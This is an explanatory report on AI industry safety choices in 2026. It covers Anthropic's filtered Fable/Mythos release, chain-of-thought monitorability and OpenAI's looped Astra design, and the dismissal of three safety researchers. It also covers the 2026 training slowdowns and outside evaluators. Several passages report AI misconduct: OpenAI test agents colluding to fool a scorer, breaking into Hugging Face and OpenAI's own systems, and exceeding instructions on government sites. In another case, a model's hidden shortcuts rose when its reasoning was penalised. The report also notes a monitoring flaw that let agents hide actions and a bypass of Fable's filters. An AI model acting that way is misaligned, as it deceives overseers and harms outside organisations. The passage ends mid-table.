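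On 9 June Anthropic released a successor under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong filters, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some filters removed, went to approved organisations. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had at first considered the model too dangerous to release.

When a filter detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable, and the user gets a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is not comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests and the new filters covered far more subjects. Biologists were affected much more than the average user, because Opus handled most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic said it had accepted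 overly broad filters to release Fable sooner.

One filter was meant to detect customers who were trying to distil Fable, which means using its answers to train a competing model. Anthropic argued that such copies might lack safeguards, but blocking them also protects its sales, so this filter was not a commercial sacrifice.

The company also took staff off other teams in the month before the launch to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It began keeping business customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, and admitted that this rule carried "real costs for us with customers".

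In October 2026, Amodei wrote in reply to a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI that Anthropic had first had a model of this class in February. By waiting until June to sell it generally, he wrote, the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) also reports his complaint that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology filters to win away its customers.

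Four months is a long wait in a market where the lead changes so often. But not all of it was due to safety, since a developer always needs some time to test a model and prepare it for sale. Anthropic lost sales during those months, but its own staff could still use the model for their work, as Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* reports.

### Pressure to loosen and to tighten

Anthropic removed one restriction the day after Fable's launch because customers objected. It had secretly limited how well Fable could help with AI research, and researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

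Two days later, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's filters and used it to identify some software flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws, and that a narrow failure did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

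Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after an absence of nearly three weeks. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new filter also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. In this case outside research changed a product at a cost to the company, but it took a government order, and Anthropic thought the finding minor.

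Over the following months the company made Fable less restrictive. In August it changed the biology filters to send about 85% fewer requests to the older model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). People could again get Fable's help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork. With the next version, Fable 5.1, the company reported 60% fewer mistaken blocks in cybersecurity. Part of that drop came from a rule change that let customers use Fable to find software flaws, though not to write programs that exploit them. Eligible businesses could also avoid the 30-day data rule, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

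The company kept its core restrictions, and in November it held back further general releases until its filters improved, so it does not seem to have abandoned its safeguards once they became expensive. But within a few months it loosened the rules that customers disliked most.

### Other reasons to wait

A shortage of computers could explain part of the delay in selling Mythos. When Fable went on sale, Anthropic included it in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to restore it when the company had enough capacity. Mythos Preview had cost customers more than twice as much to use as Fable, which suggests that it was expensive to run. In February Anthropic might not have been able to serve Mythos to everyone who wanted it. But a shortage does not explain why the company chose cyber defenders as its first customers rather than the highest bidders, or why it would build filters,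 which use more computing.

Government pressure explains the extra filter in June much better than it explains the four-month wait before it. *Suspending Fable 5 access* cites an Axios report that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the June release. If Anthropic had been waiting mainly to please the government, it would probably have waited longer.

Fear of liability is harder to assess because companies rarely discuss it in public. A bank that loses money in a cyberattack could plausibly sue the developer whose model the attackers used. Liability is a weaker motive for preventing a pandemic, since no company could pay for the damage. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, but OpenAI, which faced much the same legal risks, did not hold back GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests.

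The comparison with GPT-5.5 also supports people who think Anthropic exaggerated. According to Epoch AI, they argue that OpenAI released a model of similar ability and no catastrophe followed. Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, lists warnings from Amodei and Anthropic that appeared close to product launches or fundraising, and compares them with OpenAI's claims about GPT-2, which Amodei helped to develop. The blog concedes that it cannot prove anyone timed the warnings deliberately. Anthropic launched so many products in 2026 that almost any warning would have come close to a launch.

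Anthropic benefited from the attention. Mint's columnist thought the power of Mythos would help Amodei repair relations with the Trump administration while the company prepared to sell shares. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* used Mythos as its main evidence that governments should be able to block dangerous models. Such a law would also make Anthropic's rivals bear costs that Anthropic had already accepted.

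Even so, publicity does not explain the most expensive choices well. Anthropic could have announced a frightening model and sold it with light filters, but instead it annoyed biologists and programmers who were paying for its best product. It also disclosed the danger in April but did not claim credit for the lost lead until October, when a critic challenged it. Mowshowitz believed the company's account of the danger because it had published examples of the flaws and the world's largest technology companies had joined Project Glasswing. Those companies would soon have noticed if the model could not do what Anthropic said.

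### Developers that did less

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, made by Zhipu, one of the companies without an uplift trial in 2025, was almost as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic could not keep such abilities from others for long by holding Mythos back, but doing so gave the defenders in Project Glasswing about six months to repair their software before GLM-5.3 came close. They had less time if GPT-5.5 was already as useful to attackers as its test scores suggest.

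## Keeping models' written reasoning readable

Anthropic could put filters on its own models whatever its rivals did. Other safeguards are harder for a developer to maintain alone, because it must give up something that would make its models cheaper or better. One such safeguard is keeping the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, readable. In July 2025, researchers from rival companies jointly asked developers to keep this text useful for checking models. Developers mostly did so while they had little to give up. In September 2026, a news site reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra partly with a design that improves performance but moves some of the reasoning out of the text.

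### Why the reasoning is worth reading

In late 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They were better at maths and programming than models that answered immediately, and other developers soon built their own.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why the scratchpad is informative. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer design, which passes each word through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many steps a model can take in a row before it writes the next word. To reason for longer, it has to write something down and read it back, so some of the reasoning behind a hard task must pass through the text. On easier tasks, a model often writes its reasoning down even when it doesn't need to. Models that misbehaved in tests had written things like "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

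The text is also fairly candid because engineers reward these models for the final result, regardless of what the reasoning contains. Training on human feedback teaches a model to write answers that people like, but a reasoning model has no direct incentive to make its thoughts likeable too.

Written reasoning is still an incomplete record, because a model can act for a reason it never writes down. Korbak and colleagues warned that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence that a model is safe, and they were unsure whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. But nothing else gives such a direct account of why a model acted, and investigators relied heavily on written reasoning after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

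### Two ways to spoil it

Engineers can make a model's written reasoning unreliable by rewarding how it looks. Suppose a programming assistant sometimes passes a test by rewriting the test, and writes in its reasoning that it plans to do so. If engineers deduct points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

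A company can have innocent reasons to apply such pressure. Shorter reasoning is cheaper, and an offensive passage may embarrass the company if customers can read it. Korbak and colleagues therefore made no recommendation about showing the reasoning to users. OpenAI hid the reasoning when it released its first reasoning model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that it did so mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look good, and secondarily to stop competitors from distilling the model. Hiding the reasoning therefore served OpenAI's commercial interests as well as safety.

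Developers can also choose a design that lets a model think for longer without writing. A looped Transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times before it writes the next word. If a model has 100 layers and runs 50 of them three times, each word goes through 50 + 3 × 50 = 200 layers. The extra reasoning is in numbers that people cannot read. A little looping is much like adding more layers, but a model that looped a hundred times might need to write down almost none of its reasoning.

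*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing. At those rates, a developer that refused the design would need 2 to 10 times as much computing as a rival that used it to get the same performance. By comparison, Anthropic's first filters against biological weapons increased computing by only about 24%. The saving may be smaller in a frontier model, but even part of it would be valuable because many business customers were complaining about the cost of AI in 2026. Unwritten reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy.

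### What the 2025 paper asked for

The paper had 41 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Its two lead authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, then worked outside the companies, Korbak at the UK government's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of deception. The other authors included Pachocki and Jasmine Wang, who was then also at the Institute. All of them wrote as individuals, so the paper did not bind their employers.

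They asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, meaning how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. They also asked developers to publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, and to weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, if a model's reasoning became less readable during training, a company might go back to an earlier version. If it released a model whose design made the reasoning unreadable, it might explain that decision in the system card.

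These were mild requests. The paper set no minimum level of monitorability, and it accepted that a company might reasonably give up a little of it for a model that behaved much better. It also raised the concern that a firm commitment to protect the reasoning in its existing form could rule out better safety methods. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, later described readable reasoning as "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Many researchers felt that way, but the paper did not propose a redline.

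### How developers applied it

OpenAI did much of what the paper asked. Five months later, it published a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* so that others could run the tests. In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker described an "ongoing commitment" at OpenAI not to apply training pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. They also said future system cards would report, as an early warning, how well each model could control what it wrote in its reasoning.

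Google took a similar position in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The company says it avoids training models against the systems that monitor them, and it urges other developers to keep reasoning transparent. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety team partly credits its own research for a "tentative industry consensus" that the chain of thought is worth preserving. The team has an obvious interest in claiming credit, but many researchers had previously dismissed such reasoning as too unfaithful to be useful.

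It is hard to say how much the 2025 paper added. Pachocki writes that OpenAI saw the potential of monitoring while developing reasoning models, and has tried ever since not to supervise the reasoning. The paper may therefore have recorded a rule OpenAI already had. It probably had more influence on testing and publication, although the OpenAI staff who helped write it may have been planning the tests anyway. Haas described experts who advise uncertain officials and sometimes take posts among them, but here some of the experts already ran research at the companies they were advising.

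Following the norm also helped the developers themselves, because readable reasoning lets engineers see why a model is failing. Even so, Google accidentally broke the norm during one training run, when its penalty for taking shortcuts acted on the model's written reasoning. Anca Dragan, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, describes the mistake in a post with a colleague (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted only the shortcuts discussed in the text would have concluded that the penalty had fixed more than half the problem.

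Google cites this accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. One accident cannot show how large the effect would be in other models, but it happened in a leading company's own training and closely matches what researchers had warned about.

OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar mistakes. In some of OpenAI's training, the AI graders that help set rewards could see the reasoning, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI. OpenAI argued that this had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Anthropic had also graded reasoning by accident, according to the review. If three developers that wanted to follow the rule all broke it by accident, an outsider can hardly tell from a company's promise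 whether it is keeping the rule.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Many safety researchers were alarmed, more by the precedent than by Astra itself. OpenAI's researchers replied that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki wrote that the depth of calculation in OpenAI's current models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". (A model that ran half its layers three times, as in the example above, would have twice its original depth.) This reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report "very bad if true", but he called the clarification "great news" and urged companies to go no further.

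Two days after the article, OpenAI released Astra and said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also let the UK's AI Security Institute take measurements, and it published them in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

The Institute had the models answer competition maths problems without writing any reasoning. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of problem that the model solves half the time. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would make its score too high. Astra's written reasoning was also more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases, though the Institute could generally understand it. The Institute had little time and made no claim about how easy Astra was to monitor overall.

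OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the decline to three causes other than the new design. Reasoning is now mixed with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Korbak, who was still at OpenAI, publicly agreed that the drop came from the models' greater intelligence rather than the design or direct training pressure.

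*Astra is hard to monitor*, an analysis on LessWrong, casts doubt on greater ability as the full explanation, because the drop in monitorability was larger than past trends suggested. Outsiders could not check, since OpenAI kept the details of the design secret. If OpenAI is right that greater ability explains the drop, that is worse in one respect, because a company could follow the norm perfectly and still find its models harder to monitor every year.

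OpenAI's handling of Astra partly fits the 2025 paper. The company measured monitorability, published an unflattering result and extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all customer use in which Astra operates tools, at what it called a "significant compute cost". TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) gives a figure of 20% for the computing needed to monitor OpenAI's own systems. The added monitoring is a better candidate for costly adoption than the earlier tests and publications, although the Hugging Face incident also gave OpenAI a reason to do it.

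OpenAI still released the model. It justified this partly with evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of OpenAI's evidence of good behaviour came from reading the reasoning, which had just become a less reliable guide. OpenAI also promised in the system card not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models were safe. It did not name the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell how close Astra came to it.

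### Three dismissals

By the summer of 2026, Korbak, Balesni and Wang all worked at OpenAI. A *Wall Street Journal* account, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes how they tried to turn the norm into an agreement. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal that companies avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included Pachocki. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal, and Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Balesni also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, and says OpenAI had authorised the two of them to talk.

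After The Information's article, OpenAI searched for the source of the leak. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspect. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set the messaging app Signal to delete their chats with Greenblatt automatically. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed all three. They deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source.

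The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave was how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. Balesni says the company complained that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had no problem with the access itself.

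On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor frontier models and to keep its promise to give outside assessors access. They also warned that such abrupt dismissals would make their former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak and Balesni said they believed OpenAI had fired them for their work on safety. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying they had put safety above the company's "near-term interests".

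OpenAI answered the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, but agreed with the letter that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". It did not say what information the three had mishandled. A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

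The public evidence does not show who is right. Pachocki had publicly expressed much the same worry about a race towards unreadable models, so the three were probably not dismissed for that opinion alone. Korbak had also defended OpenAI's explanation of Astra. But Korbak and Balesni regularly dealt with outsiders on subjects close to the company's most valuable secrets, and a company can legitimately punish leaks, including leaks by safety researchers. Yet an agreement between companies needs people who will talk to those at other companies, and Korbak says that former colleagues have become afraid to do so. The dismissals may therefore have weakened the norm even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

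### Why a norm that everyone endorses can fail

A company can sincerely want the whole industry to keep reasoning readable and still gain by being the one that stops. Suppose two developers both use readable designs. Switching to an opaque one costs a developer *b*, because it loses a way to find faults in its own models. If it switches and its rival does not, it gains *g* from cheaper or better products. If only the rival switches, it loses *l* in customers. If both switch, neither gains an advantage and each is worse off by *b*. A developer that thinks its rival will switch with probability *p* does better by switching when

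(1 − *p*) × *g* + *p* × *l* > *b*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is $8 billion, *g* is $6 billion and *l* is $10 billion. A developer that is certain its rival will keep the readable design keeps it too, because *g* is less than *b*. Once it thinks the rival is more likely than not to switch, it also switches, and if both switch, each loses $8 billion. But if *g* is $9 billion, a developer gains by switching even when it is certain its rival won't.

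With the lower value of *g*, trust is enough to sustain the norm, but a false rumour can destroy it. Pachocki seems to have had this danger in mind when he warned of a race "kicked off by confused reporting". With the higher value, the norm also needs a penalty for companies that leave it. Nobody outside the companies knows which case is closer to the truth, because it depends on how much money opaque designs save. In both cases *b* covers only the developer's own losses, so it leaves out any harm an unmonitored model does to other people.

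The norm is also vague enough that a company could abandon it through a series of modest-looking steps. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not very worried about a model with twice the depth of GPT-4, but feared a slippery slope towards many more loops. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard and said it would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will.

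Some OpenAI staff doubt that the industry should organise itself around the chain of thought. Joshua Achiam argued that the technique was always too brittle to be a sound basis for long-term safety. Yo Shavit, of the OpenAI Foundation, replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it still works and nothing can replace it. Shavit has the better argument for the next year or two. Achiam's point is a good reason to invest in other methods, such as reading signals inside the model, but those methods are not yet ready to replace chain-of-thought monitoring.

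Pachocki wants governments or independent auditors to enforce shared safety standards, which would give companies more to lose by abandoning them. An auditor could check monitorability scores without knowing how a model works inside. To enforce a limit on unwritten reasoning, however, the auditor would need to see the model's design, which is the information companies guard most closely. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access close to an employee's, but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them.

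## The slowdowns of 2026

Anthropic offered METR that access in September 2026, as part of a proposal that all the leading developers slow down. By the end of November, OpenAI had halted training twice and Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. No government had ordered either company to wait, but there are several plausible explanations for the delays. In the same months, the companies' own AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, a researcher had resigned with a public warning, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public.

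### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own, and ran them without the safeguards it uses in its products. It meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from each other. It had also mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks, and those agents began looking for ways to cheat.

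Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later reconstructed what happened. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Most of these were about how to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 agents then helped break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the rest.

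OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But it had continued its tests despite two warnings in May. Late that month, one of its teams noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet, Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. OpenAI later admitted that such signals could have led it to act earlier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, also published in May, described 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

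OpenAI told the public on 21 July that its agents were responsible. In August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it made its research systems more secure. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and ran smaller experiments to check how the models behaved. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes these steps to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy.

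The company also extended its monitoring. Automated systems now check the agents' activity, and when an alert points to a serious security breach, staff are expected to halt the suspicious task if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to a quotation in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, but it still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

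### A resignation and an essay

Some industry leaders had already said they might need to slow down. In July, Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division were among those who signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the signatories said that society might need the option to gain time for safety work, but that competition made it hard for one company to do this alone. The statement did not commit their companies to any delay.

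On 9 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Coxon did not believe any company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a slowdown by everyone. He suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be needed.

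Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger said the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent systems aligned with what people want. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

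Three days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower progress. It gives two reasons. One is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, largely because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

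Amodei had not supported a pause in 2023. He says the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so safety researchers would have had little to study during a pause. The models of 2026 can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. This argument makes a delay look more useful now than in 2023, but it also gives companies a reason to keep building. If researchers learn most from the newest models, companies can always say that the next one will be more informative.

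The essay proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, developers in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Amodei repeated much of Coxon's diagnosis without naming him, but made any slowdown depend on others.

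OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also expressed support. The plan required help from governments, which were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and a Chinese state newspaper called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

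### OpenAI's second halt

On Friday 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites that summer. In one case, agents collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The agencies involved reported no damage or loss of private information. Hours later OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026). It expected to have to pause again.

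The following Monday, OpenAI halted the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company said it needed to balance the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. Holding back a product that was nearly ready to sell is a more visible sacrifice than postponing an experiment. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease.

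Google and Meta do not appear to have announced pauses like these, although their models had broken into other companies too. In August Meta disclosed a break-in that had happened during a test by an outside security firm. In September Google reported that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's later announcement, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Hassabis had supported Amodei's call for a slower pace in September, so leaders' support was a poor guide to what their company would do.

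### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest initial public offering on record. On 30 November Amodei announced in a second essay that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. He writes that the company has to slow down as well as steer at "this most treacherous stretch". No incident had prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if the work was not satisfactory by January.

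The new delay went further than Anthropic's September proposal, because the company was now holding back while its rivals carried on. It also went further than Anthropic's safety policy, which would have allowed training to start in November. But the delay covered only one model and did not restore the promise to pause that Anthropic had removed in February.

Amodei also announced an experiment. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, and compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor from running away.

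The comparison makes sense because a fixed wait matters more as the cycle gets shorter. Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every 84 days and does all its research with the newest one. A 14-day wait would make the cycle 17% longer, and a 90-day wait would more than double it. If AI later cut the cycle to 14 days, even the 14-day wait would halve the pace. In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

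OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They asked other developers to promise the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text:

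perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it 1 in 6 has a perplexity of 6. A limit could therefore be a perplexity below which no developer goes without stronger safeguards.

On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that the measure was easy to game and missed much of what makes a model capable. Developers could also stay within the limit and still improve their models through more reinforcement learning. That would be unfortunate, since the break-in at Hugging Face grew out of agents' efforts to pass a test by any means. Tech Trenches observes that OpenAI's proposal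 contained no number, timetable or enforcement body.

### What the delays cost

OpenAI estimated that its monitoring requires 20% more computing, but this applies only to running the monitored models and varies between kinds of work. If the company spends $500 million a year running those models, monitoring would add $100 million. OpenAI also said that its tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to research, but it did not publish figures for these or for the held training run.

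The length of Anthropic's delay is easier to measure than its financial cost. Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But it affects only the start of training for one model, and the company may make up some of the time before the model is ready. Anthropic also kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

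Anthropic's six-week training delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated a median postponement of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the delay. Nobody can check this modelled figure against what would have happened without the delay, but a much smaller effect seems right because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its rivals have not stopped. The delay could still be worthwhile if it makes Anthropic's next model safer, which the estimate does not measure.

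Investors did not treat the announcement as bad news. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that Monday to close at $106.45, WPXI reported. The rise is a poor measure of how investors valued the delay, because MSCI, which compiles stock-market indexes, was adding Anthropic at the end of the day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever Amodei wrote. Tech Trenches reports that the shares were up only about 7% in the morning, and some of that could also have come from traders buying ahead of the funds. The prospectus had already disclosed the delay, so investors may not have considered it new.

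### What the embedded evaluators could see

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for checking any promise to slow down. Outsiders need to see a company's schedules and computers to know whether it has paused. Under the September proposal, evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and access similar to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where a regulator's supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, though a bank cannot choose its regulator.

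METR had already seen how much the terms of access matter. OpenAI invited METR's team to investigate the Hugging Face incident for two days, then invited it back twice, for six days in total. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the researchers stayed until ten at night and could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, said the team learned some of the most important facts on its last day.

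The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on AI to analyse them, and the AI tended to accept the rogue agents' explanations. OpenAI also limited the investigation mostly to the week of the attack, which excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research's chief executive, thought this intrusion was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company had fixed the problem.

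OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, apart from the general terms of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues were able to add a statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. This safeguard at least lets readers tell whether a redaction matters. Another review, which METR and Redwood carried out inside OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, lacked it. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood gave the company 61 pages but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

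That review still led OpenAI to make changes. The evaluators found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. An evaluation can therefore help engineers a great deal even if the public learns little from it. Companies may prefer this, but it gives legislators and customers less information to act on.

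METR spent longer at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. This finding from outside the company supports one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of it.

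On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors:

| Assessor | Task | Some limits |
|---|---|---|
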